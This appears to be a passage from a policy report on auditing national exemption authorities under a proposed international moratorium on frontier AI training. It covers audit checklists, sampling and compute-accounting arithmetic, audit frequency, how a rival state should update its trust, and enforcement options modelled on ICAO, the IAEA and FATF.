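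The proposal covers only civilian AI. In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack say that systems states build for military or intelligence purposes need a separate approach. In their fuller report, they argue for starting with civilian AI because companies build most of the leading models and because arms control is slow and often fails.

### Later work and criticism

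Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an agency that would monitor projects, including firms and data centres, though he sees this and auditing national regulators as points on a spectrum. He notes that ICAO and FATF have no non-proliferation treaty behind them, so he would add an agreement allowing only states with certified regulation to import the most advanced chips.

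Scher and colleagues have a more basic objection to regulating frontier AI instead of halting it. They argue that nobody, including regulators and standards bodies, knows how to align advanced AI with human values. If they are right, every certified regulator could faithfully apply a standard that doesn't work. An exemption authority is less exposed to this problem because it starts from a ban, but it would still face the problem whenever it had to decide whether a run was safe enough.

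Others doubt that governments could set up such a body. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of proposals, reports that some researchers consider new agreements and institutions infeasible in the near future and would strengthen existing ones instead. However, IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*, an opinion article by a former OECD official, argues that governments can move quickly when they want to, citing FATF's creation in 1989.

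Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the United States, China, Britain and France were not among the governments that called in September 2026 for a possible international oversight body. Without the United States and China, such a body could oversee few frontier laboratories.

Komaitis (2026), in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, argues for building expertise in many countries and connecting it through common standards. He warns that governments risk depending on AI companies for the evidence they need to regulate those companies. An exemption authority would face this risk because it would learn the purpose of a training run mainly from the applicant.

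*Look to the Skies*, a November 2026 essay, favours an "ICAO for AI" but would leave export controls and access to computing power to bilateral deals and smaller coalitions. This would make the organisation easier to join, but it would also remove the chip ban, which is probably the strongest reason to care about certification.

### The checklist and the evidence

The table below lists nine subjects that an audit of an exemption authority would have to cover. No such audit has taken place, so the list draws on the weaknesses of the three existing schemes.

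| Subject | Evidence that would count | Evidence that would not |
|---|---|---|
| Legal powers | A law under which the authority can refuse, set conditions, enter a laboratory, stop a run and revoke an exemption | Powers that need a minister's consent |
| Independence from laboratories and ministries | A fixed term for its head, a protected budget, a log of contacts with ministers and firms, limits on staff joining firms they have judged | A legal promise to put safety first |
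| Technical staff | Staff who find the flaws in a mock application that the auditors bring | Headcounts and CVs |
| Written exemption criteria | Criteria that predate the decisions and that some applicants have failed | Wording that any applicant could satisfy |
| Register of exemptions | Every application, including refused and withdrawn ones, consistent with independent data on computing use | A list of approvals |
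| Case files | The application, the staff's analysis, any dissent and the reasons, all dated before the decision | A summary written for the auditors |
| Conditions imposed | Limits that an inspector can test, with deadlines and a named person responsible | A demand for "appropriate safeguards" |
| Inspections of exempt runs | Reports of unannounced visits, with logs that inspectors collected themselves | Declarations by the laboratory |
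| Revocations | Orders that stopped a run, and the time from breach to order | A power that nobody has tested |

An authority that seriously fails on legal powers, independence or the register should fail the whole audit, much as FATF treats failures on its core Recommendations more severely than others. Auditors should not average the nine results, because a single grave failure would barely affect the average, as with ICAO's score.

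Independence is the hardest subject to judge from documents, as the IAEA's 2007 review of Japan showed. The best evidence would be a case in which the authority refused a training run that a powerful ministry wanted. If there is no such case, auditors could look for signs of pressure in the log of contacts and interview former staff without the authority's managers in the room.

An authority can have a low refusal rate and still review applications properly. If State A's authority approved all forty applications it received, it might have approved them without scrutiny, or officials might have persuaded weak applicants not to file. Auditors could distinguish these cases by looking at withdrawn applications and early drafts. If laboratories regularly reduced the size of their training runs after talking to officials, the authority was probably applying some scrutiny.

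If the moratorium did not define safety research, auditors could only test decisions against State A's own definition. They could still ask whether the laboratory showed that a smaller model would not be enough to answer the research question, who may use the finished model, and when the laboratory must delete it.

Belfield suggests that developers submit a structured argument that a run is acceptably safe, like the safety cases that nuclear plant operators prepare. It would include evidence of the model's expected capabilities, security details and test plans. These records would make an audit easier because auditors could compare each claim with what happened. If the laboratory predicted that a model would be too weak to help with AI research, but it turned out to be able to, auditors would want to know whether the authority noticed.

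An authority that has granted few exemptions may never have had reason to revoke one. In that case, auditors could watch a drill in which officials order a laboratory to stop a training run and time how long it takes.

Some researchers already use public material to grade governments on AI regulation. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) sorts countries into tiers using sources such as cooperation agreements, court judgments and lists of which national accreditation bodies recognise one another's work. This method is inexpensive, covers many countries and could help auditors prepare. But it can't show whether officials read an application properly, because no government publishes records of that.

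### How many files should auditors read?

Suppose State A's authority has granted 40 exemptions, of which two are wrongful, and auditors choose 10 files at random. The chance that both wrongful files are among the 30 they leave unread is (30 ÷ 40) × (29 ÷ 39), or 56%, so they have a 44% chance of finding at least one. Reading 20 files would raise that chance to 76%, and they would need to read 31 to reach 95%.

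These figures hold only if auditors recognise every wrongful exemption they read. If they recognise one only half the time, they would find at least one of the two in 44% of audits by reading 20 files, and in 75% by reading all 40. The lower figures are more realistic because a wrongful exemption for State A's laboratory would look much like an honest one on paper.

With so few files, auditors should read them all. At two working days per file, a team of eight would need two weeks. Sampling makes sense for an aviation authority that has licensed thousands of pilots, but thousands of exemptions would defeat the moratorium. If time is short, the auditors should choose the files themselves and start with the largest training runs.

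### Exemptions that are not on the register

If State A allows a training run but never registers it, auditors will not find it even if they read every file. They need a separate source of information about how the country's chips have been used.

According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), verifiers looking for undeclared computing have to account for the use of every known AI data centre and make sure that no one is hiding others. For a known data centre, they could estimate total computing from electricity use or from devices attached to the chips, then subtract the declared work to find any computing that still needs an explanation.

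The accounts would have to be very accurate. A data centre with 10,000 H100 chips can perform about 3.1 × 10^26 operations a year at full speed. State A's declared run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP would use 16% of that, which would be hard to hide. But a run at the moratorium's limit of 10^24 FLOP would take only 28 hours and use 0.3% of the year's capacity, so auditors whose estimate was off by 1% could miss three such runs. Real training falls short of full speed, so each run would use a larger but still small share of the capacity.

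Baker and colleagues caution that determined states could probably evade the technical methods until researchers improve them substantially. Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews need much less preparation, but their effectiveness depends on how many people know about a training run and how loyal they are. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that inspectors' physical access to data centres can often make up for missing technology.

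A national regulator could collect some of this information routinely. Belfield proposes detailed but anonymised usage reports from the largest data centres. He also describes a scheme in which an auditor sends a coded challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with an unreported run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use, but not what it is being used for. Trager and colleagues would make an international register of specialised chips optional, but it would be nearly essential for an exemption audit, because auditors can't account for chips they don't know about.

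*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that a domestic regulator and a treaty's verification body need different things from hardware-level tools. State A's authority can order a laboratory to hand over its logs and punish it for lying. Foreign auditors also have to consider that the authority may have helped falsify the logs.

### How often should auditors visit?

If auditors come once every six years, as in FATF's current round, a 90-day training run that starts at a random time has about a 4% chance (90 ÷ 2,190 days) of being under way when they arrive. On average, they arrive three years after such a run ends. A government that knows the audit dates can start the run just after the auditors leave, which reduces the chance to zero and lengthens the wait to nearly six years.

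AI can change a great deal in three years. METR, an American research organisation, tracks the length of tasks that AI models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take skilled humans. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute estimated that this length was doubling every 4.2 months for tasks that models complete 80% of the time. At that rate it would grow nearly 400-fold in three years. That extrapolation is too long to rely on, and METR considers its own measurements above 16 hours unreliable. A moratorium would also be meant to slow this progress.

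Better algorithms would make an audit's findings go out of date sooner, even if no one trained larger models. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, unless the moratorium also restricted research on algorithms, a laboratory could match State A's exempt model three years later with about 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP, less than twice the limit. By the time auditors judged the exemption, State A might have lost most of its advantage or used it to build something better.

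More frequent visits are feasible because few countries would need them. Belfield expects that frontier AI governance could concentrate on five to ten very large companies. If ten states had exemption authorities, annual audits would mean ten a year, fewer than the 12 full state audits ICAO carried out in 2025. A 90-day run would then have a 25% chance of being under way during a visit, and the average wait for a visit would fall to six months.

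Even if auditors visited every year, most runs would start and finish between visits. Auditors could instead review each exemption before the run began. The authority would notify them of the exemption and send them the file at least 30 days ahead. Aviation regulators did something similar in 2021, when they sent targeted exemptions to ICAO for publication before the exemptions took effect. The auditors could publish an objection but not block the run, because many governments would refuse a foreign veto.

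### How can an authority show its files without giving away secrets?

An AI laboratory's most valuable secret is its model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone who copies them has the model. Auditors of an exemption authority would not need to see the weights, and the authority should avoid holding them at all. Its files would contain less dangerous information, such as the size of the training run, the data and the planned experiments, but a description of a new training method could still be very valuable to a rival.

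The simplest way to protect secrets is a reading room. Auditors would read complete files on the authority's premises, without phones or laptops, and officials would check their notes before the auditors left. This stops copying but can't stop an expert from remembering a good idea. It also lets officials remove embarrassing notes along with secret ones, so someone else would need to settle disputes over what they remove.

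*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), which concerns private bodies that evaluate AI companies, recommends an arbitration authority to decide what information is necessary and proportionate for an evaluation, whatever the company prefers. The paper also recommends paying evaluators for completing stages of the job, so that their income doesn't depend on their conclusions. Both ideas would suit auditors of governments, although State A would have to accept the arbitrator in advance.

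The authority could also prove that it had not rewritten a file. When it made a decision, it would publish a cryptographic hash of the file, a short code that a computer calculates from the contents. The code reveals nothing useful about a detailed document, but changing a single word in the file would change the code. Years later, auditors could recalculate the code in the reading room and check it against the published one. If the authority numbered its files in sequence, auditors could also notice when one was missing. Neither measure would help with a decision that officials never wrote down.

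Technical tools might eventually let auditors check a laboratory's claims without seeing its code. Baker and colleagues describe small computing clusters, secured by both sides, that would rerun part of the declared work and report only whether the results matched. Engineers have yet to build and test much of this, so for now auditors would have to rely on people reading documents under supervision.

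Military projects are harder to cover. The Chicago Convention applies only to civil aircraft, which matters little because a bomber cannot replace an airliner. But a defence ministry can train a model as capable as a commercial one. If an audit followed the IAIO proposal and covered only civilian AI, State A could move a doubtful training run into its defence ministry and avoid the exemption authority.

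A moratorium could narrow this gap by applying the same computing limit to military runs and requiring the register to list their size and dates but not their purpose. Auditors could then include these runs in the computing accounts. But auditors couldn't judge whether a secret run deserved its exemption, and a state could label any run it didn't want to explain as secret. A cap on the total computation each state may use for secret runs would at least limit the damage.

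### Do any existing regulators have these powers?

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) examined four areas of general-purpose AI governance and found that only the European Union had binding, economy-wide rules in all four. Japan and Kenya also covered all four, but without binding law.

The European Commission enforces the EU's rules through its AI Office. Under the AI Act, a company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25 FLOP in training. The Commission can demand documents, test the model and order the company to withdraw it from the market. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

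Measured against the checklist, the AI Office has strong powers to obtain information and punish companies, and it has some of the technical staff it would need. It lacks the central power to grant or refuse permission for training, because the Act regulates models that companies put on the EU market and doesn't require permission to train one. The Act also excludes military uses. The Office's independence would be a problem too, because it is part of the Commission, which promotes European AI.

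National AI security institutes have a different mix of strengths and weaknesses. Britain's AI Security Institute has specialists who test frontier models before release, so it might do well on a mock application. But it works through voluntary agreements with companies and has no legal power to stop a training run. It is also part of the government department responsible for promoting the technology industry.

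China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, requires companies to register public generative AI services and assess their security before launch. Unlike Britain's institute, it can refuse a launch. But the rules don't apply to research that a company never offers to the public, so State A's deception experiment would fall outside them.

In 2026 the United States was still discussing what kind of AI regulator to create. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) argued for independent standard-setting and auditing instead of a regulator that the White House controls. In July, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* reported that the industry and the administration could soon converge on a body like FINRA, the private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers under federal supervision. FINRA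 gets its money mainly from the firms it oversees. If an American exemption authority were funded the same way, auditors would have to check whether it had ever refused an exemption to one of its largest funders.

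## Could such audits make a national exemption credible to a rival state?

A rival state can never be certain that another state's exemption authority is sound. A passed audit can lower the rival's suspicion, but how far depends mainly on how often a lax authority would pass the same audit.

### How much should a pass change State B's mind?

The figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose State B thinks there is a 20% chance that State A's authority is lax, meaning it approves training runs it should refuse. A sound authority passes the audit 95% of the time, and a lax one 60% of the time.

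Imagine 100 authorities that look just like State A's to an outsider. Eighty are sound, and 76 of those pass. Twenty are lax, and 12 of those pass. So 12 of the 88 that pass are lax, and State B's estimate should fall from 20% to about 14%:

P(lax | pass) = (0.20 × 0.60) ÷ (0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.95) = 0.12 ÷ 0.88 ≈ 0.14

If a lax authority passes only 10% of the time, two lax authorities pass alongside the 76 sound ones, and the estimate falls to under 3%. Sound authorities pass at the same rate in both cases, so the whole difference comes from how often auditors fail a lax one.

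If State B were more hostile and began by thinking that State A's authority was 60% likely to be lax, a pass in the lenient audit would lower that estimate only to 49%, while a pass in the strict audit would lower it to 14%.

Nobody has measured how often a lax regulator passes an ICAO, IAEA or FATF review, but the IAEA's 2007 review of Japan and ICAO's purely procedural questions on exemptions give little reason to assume the rate is as low as 10%. Five passes in a row on a lenient audit would lower State B's estimate about as far as one pass on a strict audit, but only if a lax authority had an independent chance of failing each time. In practice, an authority that has learned to satisfy the auditors will probably satisfy them again.

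State B also has to decide whether to respond to the exemption for State A's laboratory, for example by granting a matching one. Suppose half of a lax authority's exemptions are wrongful, and 2% of a sound one's. The chance that this exemption is wrongful is then about 12% before the audit, 9% after a lenient pass and 3% after a strict one. Suppose also that ignoring a wrongful exemption would harm State B 20 times as much as responding would. State B should then respond whenever the chance is above 5%, so it would still respond after a lenient pass but accept the exemption after a strict one.

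Even a perfect audit would leave the 2% chance that an exemption is wrongful, because sound agencies make mistakes. If State B thought that ignoring a wrongful exemption would do it 100 times as much harm as responding, it would respond whenever that chance was above 1%, so no audit of the authority could reassure it.

### Why detection has to come in time

State A has its own calculation to make. A wrongful exemption is unattractive to it only if:

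chance of detection in time × cost imposed > gain from the run

"In time" means before State A gets the benefit it wanted. If other governments detect the problem early enough to stop the run, State A loses the run, and penalties have to supply only the rest of the deterrent.

Regulators can ground an aircraft or freeze a bank account after the event, but nobody can reliably undo a finished model. Its weights are a file that State A can copy, and Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* notes that nobody can recall weights once they leave a provider's control. Governments can cut off access to a model that its developer still holds. In June 2026 a US government directive about foreign users led Anthropic to switch off two models for everyone for 18 days, according to the same article. But Anthropic kept the models, and State A's laboratory would keep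 its own. Even if the laboratory agreed to delete its model, other states couldn't be sure that no copy remained, and the researchers would keep what they had learned.

Scher and colleagues give another reason to act before training ends. Once a model exists that could do catastrophic harm just by running, governments need more invasive measures, because they have to control its use as well as the training of new models. They worry most about a model that could automate much of AI research, because it could find more efficient algorithms and so weaken any limit on hardware. State A's gain from such a model would keep growing after the training run.

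If annual audits coincided with a quarter of 90-day training runs and auditors recognised half of the wrongful exemptions, the chance of detecting one in time would be 12.5%. To deter State A, its loss from being caught would then have to exceed eight times its gain from a wrongful exemption. Reviewing every file before the run would raise the chance of detection to 50% and lower the required loss to twice the gain, as long as somebody could then stop the run. If the auditors could only publish an objection, State A would still get its model, so penalties alone would have to exceed twice the gain.

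Penalties also have to affect the leaders who made the decision, but those leaders may leave office before a process as slow as FATF's response to the American exemption on company ownership is finished.

Very large runs leave more time for detection. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, written by members of a research group, argues that training a model well beyond today's frontier would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. An evader would have to convince the world for all that time that the chips were doing something else. An exemption removes much of this difficulty, because State A's laboratory could run its chips openly and would have to mislead others only about what the chips were for.

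### Can auditors learn anything about intent?

Auditors can establish that State A's authority has a good law, enough engineers and complete files, but State B is more worried about what State A intends. A government that plans to misuse an exemption may have excellent officials who will write convincing reasons for granting it, so a capable authority could make deception easier. This is the most serious objection to relying on audits, and inspecting the training run itself would not fully answer it. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) acknowledges that it is hard to distinguish benign AI work from dangerous work.

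The best reply is that a government planning to cheat would be reluctant to fake some of what auditors examine. If it lets its authority refuse a run that a powerful ministry wanted, for example, it gives up something it values. Suppose, again for illustration, that 70% of sound authorities and 20% of lax ones have refused at least one such run in the past five years. If State B put the probability that the authority was lax at 14% after the lenient audit, and then learned of a refusal that the auditors had not counted, its estimate would fall to about 4%.

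Records can also reveal intent. If staff regularly write down their objections before a decision, a government that overrules them leaves evidence against itself. If an authority's records never show disagreement, its staff may have agreed with every decision, or they may have learned to keep quiet.

Funding and staffing are weaker evidence, but still useful. Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* reports that the main US centre for testing AI has an annual budget of $15 million, while Britain's AI Security Institute has nearly $90 million. American developers released 59 notable models last year, and British developers released one. In China, several agencies share oversight, and some lack technical staff. Many of the best experts there work at private institutes that can't compel companies to open their models. None of these bodies grants exemptions, but if State A gave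 an exemption authority so little money for its workload, State B could suspect that the government did not want careful scrutiny. It could not be sure, since governments underfund agencies for many reasons.

A patient government could refuse exemptions for several unimportant training runs to earn trust, then approve the one that mattered. Refusals are therefore persuasive only if the refused runs were valuable. A government's intentions can also change while its institutions stay the same, so the auditors' evidence might be out of date after an election or a military crisis. Past conduct is better evidence against routine favouritism than against a single deliberate betrayal.

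Scher and colleagues' draft avoids the question of intent with a legal presumption that anyone who exceeds the limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence, whatever they claim. National approval weakens this rule, because State A's own authority would have authorised the run. Governments could adapt the presumption by treating a run as wrongful if it is missing from the register, or if the authority has no file on it that predates the authority's decision. State A would then have to prove its honesty, much as FATF requires a country to show that its controls work.

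### Should an international body approve the runs instead?

The alternative is to take the decision away from State A. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, an international technical body could pause a run if monitoring showed worrying abilities, and could ask for copies of the partly trained model. Any run large enough to need approval could use only methods on an approved list. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), a government would have five days to answer an inquiry from another signatory, whereas FATF took 20 months to publish its judgment on the American exemption. If a council initially made up of the United States and China confirmed a violation, it could require the offender to surrender AI hardware.

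Scher and colleagues start from the view that a single superintelligence built by anyone, anywhere, could kill everyone. If that is right, State B would have to respond to even a 1% risk, and no audit of a foreign agency would satisfy it. If international approval gave State B its own inspector at the site and a veto, it would not need to estimate whether State A's authority was lax. But State B's experts would still have to judge what the training run was for, so the problem of intent would remain.

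Other proposals are more centralised. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* proposes giving an international project a monopoly on developing artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work). The project would be modelled on Intelsat, the body through which governments jointly ran communications satellites. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* suggests that a monopoly would need less invasive monitoring than verified limits on many developers, but might reduce national sovereignty. The same paper finds no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that lacked a ready substitute, which is a reason for caution about any moratorium, however it handles exemptions.

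The Mint article offers an option between these positions. Its researchers would stop production of chips that can train frontier models and replace them with chips that can only run approved ones. They suggest that governments could put the remaining training chips in internationally governed "scientific preserves". State A's laboratory could then run its deception experiment in a shared facility, and State B would not have to send inspectors into the laboratory's own buildings.

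The case for national approval rests on sovereignty and secrecy. If State B held a veto, it could block medical or safety research in State A for reasons unrelated to safety, such as slowing a competitor or winning a trade concession. A two-member council that acts only by consensus could not override that veto. An international body that reads the code and data for every large run would also be an obvious target for spies. Trager and colleagues warn that states may try to use a monitoring organisation to reach frontier laboratories' technology. Scher and colleagues concede that the verification they propose could leak sensitive information and that the United States would give up its lead.

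Ratification is another obstacle. In Shapira's *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, a podcast interview, Jeremie Harris calls a treaty a non-starter because the US Senate would have to ratify it. Harris co-founded Gladstone AI, which published a US government-commissioned assessment of catastrophic AI risk. He also argues that nobody yet has the technology to confirm with confidence that China has stopped. An audit scheme could avoid ratification, since FATF works without a treaty, but it would still face the verification problem. Auditors need an independent account of a country's chips to find training runs that are missing from the register.

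Under the MIRI plan, each signatory would still have to create or empower a national agency to enforce the limits on research. MIRI also expects governments to reach a full agreement in stages. In an early stage, the United States and China would notify each other of major training runs, and audited national exemptions would fit into that period.

The choice depends largely on how much harm one wrongful run could do. A strict audit combined with advance review of the files is a reasonable safeguard if the harm would be serious but recoverable, but not if a single mistake could be fatal. Governments that disagree about this could divide the decisions by the size of the run, so that national authorities decide on runs slightly over the limit and a run fifty times over it, like State A's, needs joint approval.

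### Six changes that could add teeth

Each change below would make timely detection more likely or the consequences of being caught more severe. "None" in the table means that ICAO, the IAEA and FATF have no such rule.

| Change | Closest precedent | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Exemptions lapse when an audit is overdue | None; the EU has used expiry dates for approvals of foreign data protection law | Honest laboratories may lose permission because of a late audit |
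| Shorter cycles | FATF's cut from about ten years to six; arms control inspections | Officials spend much of each year preparing |
| Audits on demand | FATF nominations; challenge inspections for chemical weapons | Harassment, and searches for secrets |
| Rival nationals on the team | The IAEA's 2007 team in Japan; arms control inspections | Espionage, and claims of bias |
| Publication by default | FATF's reports | More pressure to soften findings |
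| Automatic loss of chip supply | None; the Montreal Protocol's ban on trade with non-members comes nearest | Severe harm if the auditors are wrong |

ICAO, the UN aviation agency, lets states postpone audits, and an old score stays valid in the meantime. If a state's AI training exemptions lapsed when an audit became overdue, the state would lose by delaying. In 2021, the European Commission similarly accepted Britain's data protection law for only four years. It later extended the deadline by six months to allow for changes in British law, so an expiry date forces governments to decide but doesn't guarantee that they will be strict. For fairness, exemptions should lapse only if the audited state caused the delay. A training run already under way could pause and later resume from its last saved copy.

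Annual audits of ten authorities, with eight auditors spending ten working days at each, would take 800 working days a year, or about four full-time staff. The total would still be small if preparation and writing tripled it. Annual audits would be harder for the host countries, because the IAEA's and FATF's procedures are too slow to repeat every year. Each audit would have to concentrate on that year's decisions and leave the law and staffing for a fuller review every few years. Rival states have accepted frequent visits before. Scher and colleagues note that START I, the 1991 nuclear arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, led to hundreds of on-site inspections in its first few years. Those inspectors were checking weapons, though, rather than reading a regulator's confidential files.

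If State B could demand an audit at short notice, State A couldn't time a training run to start just after the auditors left. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members a similar power over suspect sites, and MIRI's draft uses it as a model. No member invoked that power in the convention's first 25 years, perhaps because an accuser would have to reveal its evidence and would be embarrassed if inspectors found nothing. Under MIRI's draft, the Executive Council must approve these inspections by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of itself unless the detailed procedures provide otherwise. Blocking is harder under the chemical convention, where an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes against it. A quota of one or two demands a year would limit harassment.

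If the audit team included an auditor from State B, that person could report home that the team had seen the files and had not been lenient with State A. State B could then be more confident that a lax authority would have failed, which would make a pass more persuasive. But many governments would fear that the auditor was a spy. State A might also reject a critical report as the work of an enemy, as Russia and Pakistan did with findings against them. Letting the rival's auditor write a separate dissent, but not control the main finding, would reduce this problem.

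Under MIRI's draft, details of tests on new models would stay secret unless the head of the technical body decided that releasing them was necessary to reduce the risk of human extinction. That is sensible for technical results, but governments could agree to publish parts of an audit report by default without revealing any methods. These could include the verdict, the reasons for it, and the number of applications, refusals and revocations. Officials might be less candid with auditors if they expected their remarks to be published, so the public version should not attribute statements to individuals.

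**Automatic loss of chip supply** would be the heaviest of the six penalties, and suppliers could in principle impose it quickly. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only supplier of the most advanced machines TSMC uses. MIRI argues that a coalition controlling chips, factories and cloud access could deter and detect violations without every country joining. Governments are also reluctant to vote for penalties, and an automatic one would not need a vote. But in the lenient audit described above, a third of the authorities that failed would be sound, so an automatic rule would often punish the wrong state. The penalty could instead depend on facts that need little judgment, such as whether a state refused an audit or left a training run off the register.

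Cutting off new chips would not stop State A from training on chips it already owns. It would also work least well against China and the United States, the two countries that matter most. The United States already restricts China's access to advanced chips, so China would have less to lose. If the United States were at fault, Taiwan and the Netherlands would have to act against a country they rely on for their defence.

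Other governments could threaten to restrict access to their markets. *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (PYMNTS, 2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr that India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members make access to their combined markets conditional on safety testing and independent audits. This would put pressure on American and Chinese companies without the consent of Washington or Beijing. To use market access against a wrongful exemption, these governments would have to add a condition about the company's home regulator. They would also have to be ready to lose access to some of the best AI systems if neither Washington nor Beijing gave way.
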